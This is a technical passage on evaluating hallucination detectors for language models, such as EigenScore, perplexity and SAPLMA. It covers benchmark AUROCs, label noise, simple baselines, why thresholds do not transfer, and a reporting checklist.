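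Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which Janiak and colleagues chose to include many where the judge and word overlap disagreed. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The published precision and recall fit a sample in which people found 70 errors. The judge and word overlap each caught 67 of these, but the judge also marked 24 correct answers as wrong, while word overlap marked 100. (One passage in the paper describes word overlap as precise but prone to miss errors, which contradicts the paper's own table.) The judge was clearly better, although it mislabelled 27 of the 200 answers. Its error rate on typical answers should be lower, since this sample concentrated on difficult cases.

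Labelling mistakes unrelated to the scores pull every AUROC towards 0.5. If 10 per cent of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and 5 per cent of those labelled right are really wrong, a true AUROC of 0.76 becomes 0.72. Such mistakes shrink the differences in AUROC between scores without changing which score is ahead, but mistakes that depend on length can change the order, as the table shows.

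A fair comparison also needs a rule for refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included example questions. If a model refuses in similar words every time, its answers have a low spread, so counting refusals as hallucinations should hurt any score based on spread. *OpenHalDet* excludes refusals instead.

The paper also tests a version of effective rank that differs from the one Wang and colleagues proposed. It uses the eigenvalues of a covariance instead of singular values, and states from the final layer instead of the middle layer. Its AUROCs on NQ-Open with the judge's labels, 0.632 and 0.678, therefore don't establish how well their version would perform.

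### Rankings in 2026 benchmarks

*OpenHalDet* covers 17 datasets, including question answering, mathematics, summaries, code and tool use. It splits each dataset into 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. The table gives average AUROCs for some of its detectors. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the sampled answers overlaps, and SAPLMA is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

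| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.692 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SAPLMA | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |

On all four models, EigenScore does worse than perplexity and no better than lexical similarity. Perplexity also needs no extra answers. In the benchmark's timing test, processing up to 100 examples took 4.5 seconds for perplexity and 434 seconds for EigenScore. SAPLMA's lead is less surprising because it learns from labelled examples from the same dataset. These results are for the EigenScore variant described earlier, so they may understate the original's performance.

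The average also hides large differences between tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore has the highest AUROC of any detector on code (0.721) and the lowest on summaries (0.508). The code result comes partly from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Only about 33 of them are in the test split, so an AUROC computed on them has a standard error of about 0.09. HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, counts as much towards the average as any other dataset, but its AUROCs for Qwen3-8B are all multiples of 1/128. This suggests that the test contained only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which means that at most eight answers were right or at most eight were wrong.

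The benchmark's AUROCs also never fall below 0.50, apparently because it reverses any score whose AUROC would otherwise do so. Chance deviations in either direction then raise a useless score's AUROC above 0.50. With 10 answers of one label and 23 of the other, that AUROC would average about 0.59.

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models and four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and staying faithful to a supplied text. Each task had about 2,000 test prompts. Two scores that use token probabilities gave the best compromise between a high average AUROC and a stable ranking. One checks whether likely alternative words would change a claim's meaning, and the other combines the answer's probability with its similarity to other samples. The answer's probability alone was a strong baseline. The seven scores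 with the highest average AUROC include the number of tokens, but no log-determinant or effective rank of the sampled answers' embeddings.

The rankings barely carried over from one task to another. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and it averaged between 0.09 and 0.13 when the same model was tested on different tasks. A τ of 0.1 means that 55 per cent of pairs of scores keep their order, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Rankings agreed more between models on the same task, with τ ranging from 0.30 to 0.71. A small test on the intended task therefore deserves more weight than an average over other tasks. The models in both benchmarks are small (mostly 3 to 14 billion parameters) and fairly old, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

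### Simple baselines

A spectral score should outperform simpler measures computed from the same answers, because otherwise the eigenvalues add nothing. Four such baselines require almost no extra computation once the answers have been generated.

The first baseline is the total variance, which is the trace after subtracting the average answer. For unit vectors, the subtraction is needed because the trace of the original Gram matrix is K for every prompt. The second baseline is the mean pairwise distance. If the distances are squared, their mean is twice the total variance (calculated with a divisor of K − 1), so the two rank prompts identically and only one is needed. For unit vectors, this variance also equals one minus the average pairwise cosine. A score that performs no better than this baseline gains nothing from the shape of the spectrum. The mean of the unsquared distances gives less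 weight to a single outlying answer and can rank prompts differently.

The third baseline is the number of distinct answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It matters most for log-determinants on short answers, because these scores can come close to counting distinct answers. The fourth is length, measured both for the labelled answer and as an average over the K samples. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues that used example questions and the judge's labels, average length beat EigenScore for Mistral, with a mean AUROC of 0.713 against 0.694. For Llama, EigenScore (0.746) beat average length but not the standard deviation of the lengths (0.751).

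*OpenHalDet* and the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Janiak and colleagues all omit the trace and the number of distinct answers, so their results don't show whether the performance of EigenScore and effective rank comes from the spectrum or from overall scatter and repetition.

A score can have the same AUROC as answer length and still add information to it. One way to check is to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. Agnimo and colleagues did this on the supplied-text task by dividing answers into fifths by length. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 overall for this model but averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 within the fifths. The two scores based on the answer's probability and on alternative words kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 within every fifth for Mistral, but were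 near or below chance for both Llama models. Another check is to fit two logistic regressions on separate prompts, one with the baselines alone and one that adds the spectral score, and compare them on the test prompts with a paired test.

### Why thresholds don't transfer

A cut-off above which a system declines to answer can mean something quite different after a change in K, d or the encoder.

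An effective number can't exceed K, the number of sampled answers, so a threshold of 6 that works with ten answers would never flag anything with five. Log-determinants drift with K by amounts that differ between prompts, so no single adjustment works for every prompt.

The number of dimensions, d, affects the score when a method uses hidden states without scaling them to length one. If the typical coordinate has the same size in two models, squared lengths are proportional to d. Moving from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions then multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.25, which adds 0.22 to EigenScore in natural logarithms if the ridge is negligible. If the ridge is not negligible, the shift varies between prompts.

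Changing the encoder can have a larger effect. Suppose encoder A gives paraphrases a cosine of 0.95 and different ideas a cosine of 0.7, while encoder B gives 0.8 and 0.3. For ten unit vectors, each with coordinates that average zero, encoder A produces an EigenScore of −2.45 for paraphrases and −0.88 for different ideas, so a threshold of −1.7 separates them. Encoder B produces −1.23 and −0.19, which are both above that threshold. Encoder B ranks the two sets just as well, but a system that kept the same threshold would decline to answer even when all ten answers were paraphrases.

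One partial remedy is to set the threshold as a percentile, such as by declining the 20 per cent of prompts with the highest scores. This requires no labels, and it declines the same prompts after any change in the scores that preserves their order. But 20 per cent may be the wrong share for a new set of questions, and Bakman and colleagues showed how badly a threshold can miss its target when the questions change. Labelled prompts from the intended use are the only reliable guide. If a threshold is meant to catch 90 per cent of wrong answers, 100 labelled wrong answers are enough to estimate the share it actually catches with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

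### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares two scores should report:

1. The number of test prompts in each dataset, with separate counts of right, wrong and excluded answers.
2. The model, prompt, temperature and K, and whether every score used the same sampled answers.
3. The layer or encoder, the centring, the divisor, the ridge and any projection, for each score.
4. How the authors labelled the answers, how they treated refusals, and how often the labels matched human judgement on a random sample.
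5. How many settings they tried for each score, and which prompts they used to choose among them.
6. The AUROC of each score on each dataset, and the difference with a 95 per cent interval from a paired test.
7. The results of repeated draws, and whether the questions stayed the same.
8. The AUROCs of total variance, number of distinct answers, length and, where available, perplexity.
9. Whether the score still separates right from wrong answers of similar length.
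10. For any threshold, the data used to choose it, and the shares of wrong and right answers that it flags on new prompts.
11. A file with every prompt's scores and label, so that readers can run the paired test themselves.
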